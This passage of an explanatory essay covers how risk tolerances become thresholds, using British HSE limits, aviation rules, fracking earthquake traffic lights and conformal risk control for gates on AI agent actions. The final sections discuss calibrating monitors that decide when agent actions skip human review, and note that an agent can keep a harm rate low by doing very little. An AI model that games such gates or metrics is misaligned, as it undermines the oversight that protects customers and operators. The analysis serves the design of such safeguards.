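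British limits began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear station. In 1986 the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE then looked at deaths at work and found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. According to guidance from the University of Glasgow, a Royal Society study group had already concluded in 1983 that a 1 in 1,000 risk at work might be acceptable. HSE's figure has some basis in data, although HSE admitted to gaps in the statistics. But a roofer with few other job offers hasn't accepted a risk in the same sense as someone who chooses to ski.

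The limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, has less justification. HSE thought the public's limit should clearly be at least ten times lower than the workers', and then observed that the result happened to match the risk of dying in traffic. Michael Barnes, the inspector at a later inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted his number as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because their builders could achieve it.

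HSE's third number is 1 in a million a year, below which it would not usually ask for further precautions. That is about the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people ordinarily behave. Between the limits, companies must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and this duty usually determines what they have to do. "These limits rarely bite," HSE wrote in 2001, when the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. It called the numbers guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. Industry uses them widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that it often misuses them.

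In aviation, the failure of a system that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from a group of European regulators, sets out the derivation:

- Past aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
- Failures in aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours, and new designs should do no worse.
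- An aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each may occur once per billion hours.

The first step and the 10% come from data, but requiring new aircraft to match the past is a choice. The regulators say they picked the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each could meet the one-in-a-billion limit while the total was ten times the target. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an accident rate four times as high and reaches the same limit, because it sets its target below the historical rate. The final number therefore depends less on the accident record than the derivation suggests.

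No operator could confirm this rate by flying, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The European guidance says that a record of no failures is never enough to show that a part's failure is this unlikely, and it handles software through separate standards because nobody can count the remaining errors. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, makes an exception for some emergency evacuation equipment. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate its probability, so the FAA requires particular design features instead.

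"One in a million" is also a general standard for cancer risk from food and pollution. Kathryn Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) traces it to 1961, when two statisticians suggested 1 in 100 million as a risk so low that it amounted to safety. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, then relaxed it to 1 in a million in its 1977 rule. Econlib also says the standard came from the agency's search for a number that was essentially zero, and notes that an average person has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying every hour. The standard didn't come from any measurement of how much cancer risk people accept.

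The cancer standard also differs from HSE's limit of 1 in a million because it applies to a lifetime of about 70 years, while HSE's applies to a single year. Over 70 years, HSE's figure adds up to about 1 in 14,000. A company that borrowed "one in a million" without its time period could be wrong by a factor of 70.

### From a yearly tolerance to a rate per deletion

Dividing a limit on total harm by the number of actions gives a limit for each action. HSE's 1988 report suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years across a whole programme of reactors would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, each could have such an accident only once every 200,000 years.

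Suppose the managers in the deletion example decide to accept one unrecoverable loss in five years. The agent makes 20,000 deletions a year, so the average rate of unrecoverable loss after the gate must be at most

1 / (5 × 20,000) = 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%.

The break-even probability without a backup is 0.2%, which is 200 times the tolerance. The break-even probability applies to each deletion before review, while the tolerance limits the average across all deletions after review. A gate set at 0.2% could still meet the tolerance if nearly all deletions scored far lower. But if every deletion scored just under 0.2%, the gate would let them all through and the firm could expect about 40 losses a year.

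Those 40 losses would cost $400,000 at $10,000 each, the same as reviewing every deletion. The two outcomes are equally good under the break-even calculation, but the tolerance rules out the 40 losses. For the formula to give a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a lost record would have to cost $20/0.00001, or $2 million. Managers who choose this tolerance believe either that the $10,000 estimate leaves out most of the harm or that customers are entitled to protection whatever it costs.

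HSE calls these two approaches utility-based and equity-based. The utility-based approach sets no upper bound on risk, so it can justify any number of losses if prevention is expensive enough. It also ignores who suffers them. The equity-based approach ignores cost and can require spending far out of proportion to the benefit. HSE uses both, with a limit that ordinary benefits can't override and a comparison of costs and benefits below it. The firm can do the same by treating the tolerance as a cap and using the break-even probability to decide whether to reduce risk further. HSE's limits rarely matter because most industries are already well below them, but this firm's cap is much stricter than its break-even probability.

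Review alone may not be enough to meet the threshold. Suppose 0.1% of deletions are wrong before any check, which is 20 a year, and reviewers catch 90% of them. Two wrong deletions a year would still get through.

| Arrangement | Unrecoverable losses a year |
|---|---|
| No review, no backups | 20 |
| Every deletion reviewed, no backups | 2 |
| No review, one backup in 20 fails | 1 |
| No review, one backup in 100 fails | 0.2 |
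| Every deletion reviewed, one backup in 20 fails | 0.1 |

Only the last two rows meet the tolerance of 0.2 losses a year. Reliable backups are enough to meet it without any review, while reviewing everything without backups still results in ten times the tolerated number of losses.

Backups also make the target easier to verify. By the rule of three, the firm would need 300,000 deletions without an unrecoverable loss to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, which would take 15 years. It could instead use 3,000 clean deletions to show that fewer than 0.1% of deletions are wrong, and 300 successful test restores to show that fewer than 1% of backups fail. The firm can multiply these rates to get 1 in 100,000 only if a wrong deletion doesn't make the backup more likely to fail, as one did at PocketOS.

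The firm also has to say what "one loss in five years" means. If it is an average, there is a 26% chance of two or more losses in any five years. If the managers want to be 95% sure of no more than one, the rate has to be about 1 in 280,000. If the number of deletions doubles, each one must be half as likely to cause a loss to keep the same yearly total, even though the break-even probability stays the same. If four other agents can also destroy records, all five have to share the allowance. An equal split, like the one in the aviation guidance, is simple, but it ignores that some agents are easier to make safe than others.

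### When the people exposed don't set the limit

The firm gains from fast, cheap deletions, while customers bear much of the harm from a lost record. In its 1988 report, HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while others further away share the benefits. HSE argues that the people who bear such a risk should make the final judgement about it, with advice from experts. In practice, their representatives make the judgement, as ministers did for the residents of Canvey Island.

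A risk can be unacceptable even when its average level is low. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the level that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the landlords saved money while their tenants, many of them young, faced the danger.

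Averages also depend on who is included. Barnes suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant. HSE declined to make this a regulatory limit because the average would change with the number of temporary or low-risk staff counted. The firm's 1 in 100,000 has the same weakness, so if customers with merged accounts suffer most of the losses, the firm should set a separate limit for them.

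The firm could tell customers how much harm it tolerates and offer a stricter gate to those willing to pay for it. Customers' choices would be better evidence of what they accept than years without complaints, provided they understand the risk and could switch to another firm.

### After a visible accident

Tolerance can change quickly. HSE notes that what people find tolerable depends on the time, the society and whether a country is at war. A quiet period can also loosen standards. In 2008, for example, the owner of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant postponed protection against a larger tsunami, three years before one flooded the site.

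An accident can also show that a limit measured the wrong harm. The American goals of 1986 count deaths. The Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area, but its radiation caused few if any deaths. A plant could therefore meet both goals and still have an accident that most people would consider a disaster. In 1980, the American advisory committee had discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies, but it didn't propose a limit on such losses.

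After an accident, people may revise both their estimate of the risk and their tolerance for it, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the firm suffers an unrecoverable loss in its first year. Even if the gate were meeting its target of one loss in five years, this would happen about 18% of the time, so the loss is only weak evidence that the gate is missing it. After seeing the effect on a customer, the managers may still decide that they can accept only one such loss in 50 years. That would be reasonable, but they should record that the required rate became ten times stricter because their values changed.

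## How were stopping thresholds set for earthquakes caused by fracking?

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, releases gas from shale by pumping in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock. If the fluid reaches a fault, it reduces the force that holds the two sides together, and the fault can slip and cause an earthquake. Most wells cause none that people notice. About 1% of fracked wells in the United States and Canada are linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, according to *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing* (Baptie, Segou and colleagues, 2022), a review for the British government. In some areas the share is above 30%.

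Regulators usually control the danger of earthquakes from fracking with a traffic light rule, which engineers first used for human-caused earthquakes at a geothermal project in Berlín, El Salvador. The rule is normally based on the magnitude of each tremor. The operator pumps freely below an amber threshold, takes precautions such as pumping less fluid above it, and stops pumping above a red threshold.

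Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means about ten times as much ground movement at the same distance. Larger tremors are also rarer. The number N of tremors of at least magnitude M follows the Gutenberg–Richter law,

N = 10^(a − bM),

where a reflects how active the area is and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, tremors become ten times rarer with each unit.

### Tremors after the pumps stop

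A traffic light rule acts when the fluid is already underground, unlike the gate in the deletion example, which acts before the agent deletes anything. Pressure can go on spreading towards a fault after the pumps stop. The operator can remove some of the fluid by letting it flow back up the well, but the largest tremor may still be to come. A worldwide comparison that Baptie and colleagues cite found that magnitudes rose after pumping stopped in 25% of cases, usually soon afterwards, and that magnitudes could jump suddenly by up to 1.6 units within a sequence. On that evidence, a red threshold may need to be as much as two units below the magnitude that regulators want to prevent.

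Critics of fixed thresholds point to Basel in Switzerland, where engineers injected fluid beneath the city for a geothermal project. They stopped when a tremor exceeded the red threshold of magnitude 2.9, but several larger ones followed. Thousands of people felt the largest, which had a magnitude of 3.4, and the developers eventually abandoned the project. The order to stop came too late because the threshold was only half a unit below the magnitude of the largest tremor.

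A much larger gap would not have been enough at Pohang in South Korea. A geothermal project there had a red threshold of magnitude 2, later raised to 2.5. In November 2017 the project triggered a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that killed one person, injured 135 and damaged more than 57,000 buildings. Baptie and colleagues note that once a fault extends beyond the fractured rock, local geology determines how large the earthquake can be, regardless of how much fluid the operator injects.

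Neither case proves that a strict limit would fail. The Oil and Gas Authority, then Britain's regulator, looked at earthquakes above magnitude 4 around the world and found that each had happened where there was no traffic light rule, where the operator hadn't followed the rule, or where the thresholds were too high to have any effect. Engineers at a geothermal well in Helsinki also stayed below a limit by adjusting the injection rate as tremors came in. They avoided a magnitude 2.0 event, at which the local authorities would have stopped the project.

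### How Britain arrived at 0.5

In spring 2011 the energy company Cuadrilla fracked Britain's first dedicated shale gas well, Preese Hall, near Blackpool in north-west England. On 1 April, while the well was closed and still under high pressure, the area had a magnitude 2.3 tremor. Another, of magnitude 1.5, followed in May. Cuadrilla's consultants proposed that future operations should stop at 1.7, which they calculated as

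2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7.

Damage was estimated to begin at magnitude 2.6, based on a German standard for vibration in buildings. The largest increase in magnitude expected after pumping stopped was 0.9.

The government asked three experts to review this work. In *Preese Hall Shale Gas Fracturing Review & Recommendations for Induced Seismic Mitigation*, Green, Styles and Baptie (2012) considered 2.6 cautious, because a tremor of that size was unlikely to cause structural damage. But they thought 1.7 was too high and recommended 0.5 instead.

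Green and colleagues objected to a limit of 1.7 mainly because it would have required no action before the 2.3 tremor. The largest tremor before it, on 31 March 2011, had a magnitude of 1.4. Any limit up to 1.4 would have required action, so the events of 2011 don't explain why they proposed one as low as 0.5. They also wanted fewer tremors that residents could feel and a wider margin against damage. British coal mining had caused minor superficial damage with tremors as small as 1.7, although mining tremors are shallower. Finally, a low limit would allow for the delay between injecting fluid, detecting a tremor and responding. Green and colleagues gave no calculation that leads from these aims to 0.5. They suggested it for the next few operations and expected regulators to adjust it with experience.

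Ten years later, Baptie and colleagues justified the limit by writing that it kept the probability of a magnitude 2.5 tremor, which people nearby would probably feel, to about 1%. The 2012 review doesn't give this reason, even though Brian Baptie also worked on it. The figure matches the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the share of tremors above magnitude 0.5 that also exceed 2.5 is 10^(−2b), or 1% if b is 1.

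That 1% applies to each tremor above the limit, so the overall chance of exceeding magnitude 2.5 grows if the operator keeps resuming work. After six such tremors, the chance that at least one exceeds 2.5 is about 6%, if they are independent. The 1% also depends on b. The Preese Hall tremors included unusually few small ones, which implies a low b, and if b were 0.8, the chance per tremor would be 2.5%.

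The reviewers and the consultants also disagreed about whether fracking would cause earthquakes at other wells. The consultants thought this was very unlikely, because the Preese Hall earthquakes had required an unlucky combination of conditions. The reviewers, Green and colleagues, replied that nobody had identified the fault responsible, so nobody could say how many similar faults there were. Fracking at each of Cuadrilla's next two wells caused tremors that people felt.

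### Six red lights and a moratorium

The British government's 2013 rules set the red threshold at magnitude 0.5, but a red light didn't end work on a well. The operator had to stop pumping, reduce the pressure, check the well for damage and wait 18 hours. It could then continue if the regulator agreed. Baptie and colleagues point out that this made the British red light work like an amber one.

Cuadrilla tried again at Preston New Road, also near Blackpool. Its first well there set off six red lights in late 2018, according to *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023). Some people nearby felt the largest tremor, which had a magnitude of 1.6. In August 2019 Cuadrilla began pumping at a second well, and the sixth round led to another 1.6 on 21 August. It finished a seventh round on 23 August. A 2.1 tremor followed the next day, and a 2.9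 on 26 August, about 72 hours after pumping had stopped and four times as long as the compulsory pause. Cuadrilla had completed only seven of 47 planned rounds when work ended, and on 2 November the government imposed a moratorium.

The consultants' limit of magnitude 1.7 would not have halted pumping at this well before the seventh round. Magnitudes then rose from 1.6 to 2.9. That increase of 1.3 was larger than the 0.9 the consultants had allowed for, although the extra round of pumping may have contributed to it.

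If a red light at magnitude 0.5 had ended work permanently, there would have been no seventh round and probably no 2.9 tremor. The same rule would have closed the 2018 well at the first of its six red lights, though continuing there caused no tremor larger than 1.6. That closure would have been a false alarm only if a 1.6 tremor does not count as harm.

### From a tolerance to a magnitude

In 2021 three Stanford geophysicists proposed a way to calculate the limit from the amount of harm that people will tolerate. Schultz, Beroza and Ellsworth, in *A risk-based approach for managing hydraulic fracturing–induced seismicity*, start with a possible well site and a possible red threshold, and then work through four steps:

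1. Assume that a tremor has crossed the threshold and the operator has stopped pumping. Draw a random magnitude for the largest tremor that follows.
2. Estimate the shaking at each place nearby from the magnitude, distance, depth and type of ground.
3. Use a population map to estimate how many households would notice the shaking and how many homes it would damage, with a fragility curve for damage and a similar curve for nuisance. Later versions also estimate the risk that a collapsing building kills someone.
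4. Repeat this with other random values, 300 times for Texas and 3,000 for Britain, and take the median.

The stopping threshold is the highest one that keeps the median harm within the tolerance, found by repeating the calculation for a range of thresholds. If nuisance, damage and deaths lead to different limits, the lowest applies.

The first step depends heavily on how many tremors happen after pumping stops. Suppose that a share R of the tremors in a sequence occur during pumping, and that early and late tremors follow the same Gutenberg–Richter law. The chance that the largest one comes late is then 1 − R. The worldwide average for R is 77%, which gives 23%, close to the 25% of cases in which magnitudes actually rose. The typical difference between the largest late tremor and the largest early one is

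(1/b) × log₁₀((1 − R)/R).

For Britain, Schultz and his co-authors used an average b of 1.05. If R is 86%, the worldwide median, the largest late tremor is typically about 0.75 magnitude units smaller than the largest early one. If R is 25%, it is about 0.45 units larger.

### Texas: one red light or 28

The first study covered the Eagle Ford, a shale formation in southern Texas, and set two tolerances. One was a 50% chance that 300,000 households would feel shaking described as "exciting", one step above "just felt". The other was a 50% chance of at least slight damage to 30 homes. Only about 0.2% of people report the shaking they feel, and Schultz and colleagues chose the figure of 300,000 to keep those reports manageable. They call both tolerances "subjective value judgments". Because the method uses the median, the harm would exceed the stated number about half the time.

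The limits ranged from magnitude 2.0, beside the Mexican border cities of Nuevo Laredo and Piedras Negras, to 5.0, in nearly empty country where there was little to damage. The 5.0 limit is based only on the tolerance for damage. The limits based on nuisance varied only from 3.7 to 4.1, because people can feel earthquakes of this size hundreds of kilometres away. A regulator who applied both tolerances would therefore never allow more than about 4.1, and the average limit would be 3.8.

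Schultz and his co-authors then counted how many past earthquakes in the area would have set off a red light. The count was four under their own tolerances, one under the most permissive tolerances they tried, and 28 under the strictest. All three counts used the same earthquakes, so the difference came entirely from the choice of tolerance.

They also tested which inputs most influenced the limits. The magnitude of the largest late tremor mattered most, followed by the equation that predicts shaking. Shaking is difficult to predict even close to a well. Green and colleagues found that readings from the two stations nearest to the magnitude 1.5 tremor at Preese Hall differed by a factor of about ten. The curve that converts shaking into nuisance also affected the nuisance limits, while population, depth and ground type had little effect.

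This ranking is useful for deciding what to research next, but it doesn't include the tolerance. Better forecasts of late tremors would make the limit for a given tolerance more accurate, but they wouldn't help a regulator choose between the tolerance that gives one red light and the tolerance that gives 28.

### Inferring what Britain tolerates

Schultz and colleagues tried to infer what people in Britain would tolerate from how they had reacted to past tremors. They classified six tremors by the social and political response. *Induced seismicity red-light thresholds for enhanced geothermal prospects in the Netherlands* (Schultz, Muntendam-Bos and colleagues, 2022) had already used this approach for geothermal wells, deriving limits between magnitude 1.8 and 3.0 from Dutch earthquakes of magnitude 3.4 and 3.6.

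| Tremor | Magnitude | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Preston New Road, December 2018 | 1.6 | Tolerable |
| Preston New Road, 21 August 2019 | 1.6 | Tolerable |
| Preston New Road, 24 August 2019 | 2.1 | Aggravating |
| Preese Hall, April 2011 | 2.3 | Intolerable |
| Preston New Road, 26 August 2019 | 2.9 | Intolerable |
| Horse Hill, February 2019 (probably natural) | 3.2 | Intolerable |

Researchers simulated the effects of the magnitude 1.6 and 2.9 tremors of August 2019 and set the tolerance at the middle of the range where the two sets of results overlapped. This allowed for 9,571 homes where people could just feel the shaking and 2,719 where they would find it somewhat frightening. The tolerance for damage was a tenth of a home with visible fine cracks, which is practically none. For deaths, they used an existing guideline of a one-in-a-million risk for a person who is almost always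 indoors.

The resulting limits range from magnitude 1.2 to 2.5. The limit is about 1.7 near Blackpool, 1.3 around Manchester and 2.3 on part of the east coast, where fewer people live. Nuisance or damage, rather than the risk of death, determined the limit in every location.

The damage curves come from Groningen, a Dutch gas field where extraction has caused many small earthquakes. Schultz and his co-authors chose them because they cover light damage from small tremors. For the 2.9 tremor, the curves predicted fine cracks in 61 homes and cracks wider than a millimetre in 0.01 homes. Residents reported fine cracks in 97 homes and wider cracks in 50. The study describes the predictions as approximately comparable with the reports, which is fair for fine cracks, but residents reported 5,000 times as many homes with wider cracks as the curves predicted. Nobody verified the reports, and some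 residents may have blamed the tremor for old cracks. Even so, this comparison can't show that the Dutch curves accurately predict wider cracks in British houses.

The study's nuisance figures also seem inconsistent. It classifies the 2.9 tremor as intolerable, but its average estimate is that 6,249 homes just felt it, fewer than the 9,571 it treats as tolerable. The two figures may count homes differently, but the study doesn't explain the gap.

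### Does a ban reveal a tolerance?

Even with perfect estimates of the harm, people's reactions would give only a range for what they will tolerate. If they accepted the 1.6 tremors and rejected the 2.9, their limit lies somewhere in between, and taking the midpoint is a choice. The range is wide, since the ground moved about 20 times as much in the 2.9. The 2.1 tremor does little to narrow it, because the 2.9 followed only two days later, with no pumping by Cuadrilla in between, and nobody can know how the public or the government would have responded to the 2.1 alone.

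The classification also relies on the assumption that a lack of protest means acceptance, which Fischhoff and his colleagues criticized in Starr's work. Few people felt the magnitude 1.6 tremor in 2018, so the lack of protest may be weak evidence of what a larger group would accept.

According to IBTimes UK's *Labour Declares War on Fracking*, Liz Truss's government lifted the fracking moratorium in 2022, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, soon restored it. The 2019 tremors were the same under both prime ministers, so a ban depends on more than shaking, and the moratorium does not by itself show that the magnitude 2.9 tremor was intolerable.

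People's tolerance of a tremor also depends on its cause. For decades, British communities lived with coal-mining tremors of up to magnitude 3.1, which is larger than the one that ended fracking. Schultz and colleagues explain this by citing surveys which found that people in Britain are far less tolerant of earthquakes from fracking than from other ways of extracting resources. The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the inferred tolerance reflects attitudes to fracking as well as to shaking. Schultz and colleagues suggest adapting their results to geothermal energy and carbon storage, but a regulator who did so would need new evidence about what people tolerate from those industries.

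These reactions are better evidence of what went wrong than of what would have been acceptable. They support keeping tremors near Blackpool well below magnitude 2.9, but they don't justify choosing a threshold of 1.7 over 1.4 or 2.0.

### Would the calculated limit have worked?

The calculated limit near Blackpool, magnitude 1.7, happens to equal the limit Cuadrilla's consultants proposed in 2011. A limit of 1.7 would not have stopped the final round of pumping at the second Preston New Road well, because the last tremor before it was magnitude 1.6.

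The main reason is that the calculation used worldwide data on late tremors. The worldwide median is for 86% of tremors to occur during pumping, but in the first six rounds at this well the figure was 48%. Schultz and colleagues recalculated the limit after each round. In the fifth round only 37% of tremors occurred during pumping, and by the formula above, the largest late tremor would typically be about 0.2 units larger than the largest early one. Recalculating lowered the limit by about the same amount, so the 1.6 tremor in the sixth round would have set off a red light and ended the work. The same procedure would have let the 2018 well continue.

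The result is promising, but Schultz and his co-authors tested the idea on a well whose outcome they already knew. They caution that nobody has established whether the share of late tremors in one round predicts the share in the next. They couldn't test the method at Preese Hall because they had too little data.

Using medians also makes the limits less strict. Most simulated tremors do little harm but a few do a great deal, so the average harm is higher than the median. Limits based on the average would be lower, but the average depends on rare, large earthquakes that the model represents poorly.

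### The argument over raising the limit

Britain's 0.5 was the lowest red threshold anywhere that companies had fracked. California's is 2.7, and those of Illinois, Alberta and British Columbia are 4.0. British rules were also inconsistent between industries. Mines and conventional oil and gas fields had no specific rules on earthquakes, while geothermal projects in Cornwall follow vibration limits written for blasting and quarrying. A study that Baptie and colleagues cite found that a 0.5 tremor at Preston New Road might shake the nearest building about as much as barely noticeable pile driving. In 2022 the government asked the British Geological Survey whether such differences remained justified. Baptie and colleagues suggested that regulators could consider the same risk targets for every energy industry that might cause earthquakes, but didn't propose a new threshold.

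However, a British red light paused work for 18 hours, while a red light elsewhere usually ends work on the well, so comparing the thresholds alone is misleading. Schultz and colleagues calculated 1.7 as a limit for ending work permanently. They recommend an amber threshold two units lower, which would be −0.3 near Blackpool, so an operator would have to take precautions sooner than under the old British rule. A regulator who raised the red threshold from 0.5 to 1.7 but kept the 18-hour pause would be using a number calculated for a much stricter rule.

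The 2012 reviewers expected experience to show whether the 0.5 threshold should change. The next two wells gave little reason to raise it, since one had six red lights and the other caused the largest tremor of all.

The moratorium has made the question less urgent. In a parliamentary answer in June, the energy minister confirmed that it was still in effect for shale gas in England (*Fracking*, Whitehead, 2026). The government introduced the Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026, but Parliament has not yet passed it. The bill would remove the regulator's power to grant new petroleum licences and effectively ban fracking, according to the law firm Travers Smith (*The Energy Independence Bill*, 2026).

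The moratorium itself, as Drill or Drop's *Ban must "shut the door" on all forms of fracking* (2026) explains, applies only to fracking that uses more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in one stage or 10,000 in total. In September 2026 the government said it would not ban smaller operations, according to Drill or Drop's *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking* (2026). One advantage of a volume limit over a magnitude limit is that the operator knows the volume before pumping begins. Green and colleagues also found that the number of tremors rises roughly in proportion to the volume injected. But the volume doesn't show whether there is a fault nearby that is ready to slip, and at Preese Hall nobody had found the fault even after it had moved.

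## Can a small set of labelled cases guarantee a threshold, and keep it valid in use?

British regulators had data on only a handful of tremors when they chose a stopping threshold. An operator that has recorded a score and an outcome for hundreds of past actions can choose its threshold by a rule with a proven limit on error. The firm in the deletion example could build such a record by having someone check past deletions against the customers' requests and label each one right or wrong. The managers would still have to choose the limit on error, and the rule would then determine the threshold.

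### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a rule that works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. For the firm, it has four steps:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable average loss per proposed deletion.
2. Collect n past deletions with scores and outcomes, none of which helped to build the score.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the average loss if every deletion scoring at or below it had run without review.
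4. Take the loosest threshold for which (n/(n+1)) × observed loss + B/(n+1) is at most α, where B is the largest loss that one deletion can cause. If no threshold qualifies, review everything.

Suppose the loss is 1 when a wrong deletion runs and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. If k wrong deletions score at or below the threshold, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 labelled deletions and a limit of 0.5%, k can be at most 4, so the firm sets the threshold just below the fifth-lowest score among the wrong deletions.

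If none of the labelled deletions was wrong, the condition is 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. A limit of 1% then requires at least 99 cases, and a limit of 0.2% requires at least 499. The firm's log of 400 clean deletions gives 1/401, or just under 0.25%, so the firm could let every deletion run under a limit of 0.25% but would have to review them all under a limit of 0.2%.

B also affects how many cases the firm needs. Suppose the firm wants to lose no more than $20 per deletion on average. Without backups, B is $10,000 and the firm needs 499 clean cases. If backups always work, B is $500 and 24 clean cases are enough. If the loss has no upper limit, no number of cases is enough.

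The term B/(n+1) counts the next deletion, whose outcome is still unknown, at the largest possible loss, B. If the average loss over all n + 1 deletions is within the limit with that worst-case value, it is within the limit whatever the actual loss turns out to be. When the new deletion is of the same kind as the old ones, its expected loss is no higher than that average. The proof also requires that loosening the threshold never reduces the loss from any case. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

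The limit applies to harm per proposed action rather than harm per action that runs. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Its formula divides the harmful actions that run by all proposed actions, but the paper states that setting α to 1% keeps the harmful share of autonomous actions to 1% on average. If the gate let only half of the proposed actions run, up to 2% of those could be harmful.

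The basic rule can't limit the share of executed actions that are harmful, because loosening the threshold can lower that share by adding mostly harmless actions. For such cases, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, test each candidate threshold separately and keep those for which the data rule out too high a risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the average guarantee, which then depends on how much the risk changes when one case is added or removed.

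Staying within a limit doesn't show that a gate reduces harm either. On 150 phone tasks designed to be dangerous, the harm rate was 4.37% with CORA and 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without a gate. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can keep its harm rate low by doing very little. AutoGLM handled 44% of the tasks correctly and CORA handled 80%, so the gate may still have been worthwhile.

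### An average guarantee or 95% confidence

Conformal risk control limits the average loss across all the sets of cases that a firm might have collected, but a firm has only one set, which may contain unusually few errors. If 0.3% of deletions are wrong, there is still a 22% chance that a sample of 499 contains no errors. The firm would then let every deletion run, at an error rate one and a half times its limit. The guarantee still holds because samples with more errors would lead to stricter thresholds, which bring the average down. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 cases and a limit of 10%, a closely related method has a 48% chance of exceeding the limit.

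A firm that wants more assurance can use the method in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). For each threshold, the firm calculates an upper bound on the loss at, say, 95% confidence. It then chooses the loosest threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every stricter threshold. If no labelled deletion was wrong, this is the calculation behind the rule of three, and a limit of 0.2% requires about 1,500 cases instead of 499.

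Both guarantees require many labelled cases when the limit is strict. The managers would tolerate one unrecoverable loss in 100,000 deletions. At that limit, even the average guarantee would require 99,999 clean cases, or five years of deletions.

Bates and colleagues suggest that, for a limit of 0.1%, about 10,000 cases are enough to bring the upper bound close to the true risk. That seems optimistic for rare harms that either happen or don't. If 10 of 10,000 cases are wrong deletions, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the 90% upper bound is still about 0.15%.

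### Why CASEL could certify only 1.4%

The choice of formula for the upper bound can matter more than the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues tested a high-probability rule in the simulation they had used to compare controllers. They kept one action, with its score and outcome, from each of 40,000 runs. They then used the rule to search 20 candidate thresholds for one that would keep the average loss from unreviewed actions within a given limit at 90% confidence.

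The tightest limit the rule could certify was 1.4%, although the true loss at the chosen threshold was only 0.35%. With 160,000 records, the rule certified a limit of 0.9%, but it certified 0.8% in only eight of 20 repetitions. The true loss never exceeded the certified limit, so the rule was safe but much stricter than necessary.

The gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the condition

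observed loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2m)) ≤ limit,

where K is the number of candidate thresholds, δ is the allowed chance of error and m is the number of recorded actions that would run without review. At the certified threshold, m was about 25,000. With K = 20 and δ = 0.1, the square root is about 1.03%. The rule therefore couldn't have certified a limit of 1% at that threshold even if none of the 25,000 actions had caused any loss. Halving this margin takes four times as many records.

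Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which half the actions cause no loss and half cause the largest possible loss. When harm is rare, the average varies much less from sample to sample. For losses that are either 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation takes this into account. The difference is enormous for a record with no harm:

| Limit on loss | Cases for the average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence, exact | Cases for 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
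|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 300 | about 15,000 |
| 0.2% | 499 | about 1,500 | about 374,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 3,000 | about 1.5 million |

Bates and colleagues include the simple Hoeffding bound only as an illustration. They recommend the exact calculation when every loss is 0 or 1. For other bounded losses, they recommend a formula by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to how much the losses vary. If the losses in the CASEL test had all been 0 or 1, the exact bound for the same threshold would have been about 0.46%.

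Testing 20 thresholds at once also widened the margin, because the rule divided the 10% chance of error among them. *Learn then Test* describes a way to avoid this. The operator fixes an order for the thresholds before seeing the data, tests them one at a time and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 10%, which would have cut the margin from 1.03% to about 0.68%. The order matters because very few past actions may score below the strictest threshold, so if the operator starts there, the first test could fail for lack of data.

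### Where the assumptions fail

These guarantees assume that the labelled cases are independent. An agent that misreads a list of accounts at the start of a run may get every later deletion in that run wrong. If the firm's 1,500 labelled deletions came from 15 runs of 100, they may amount to only 15 independent observations. Even if all 15 runs were free of errors, the firm couldn't rule out a fault that affects 18% of runs. This is why Zhang and colleagues kept only one action per run.

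*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) divides the allowed error among the steps of a run. It calibrates the gate on actions known to be violations, so that few similar ones would get through. This can require more violations than anyone has recorded. With a 5% limit and runs of ten steps, the formula would need at least 199 violations to let any action through. With Anthropic's 52 dangerous commands, it would block every action.

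The labels also have to be right. Mistakes that the firm's checks miss weaken these guarantees, just as unreported mistakes weaken the rule of three. Labelling more data the same way wouldn't reveal the problem.

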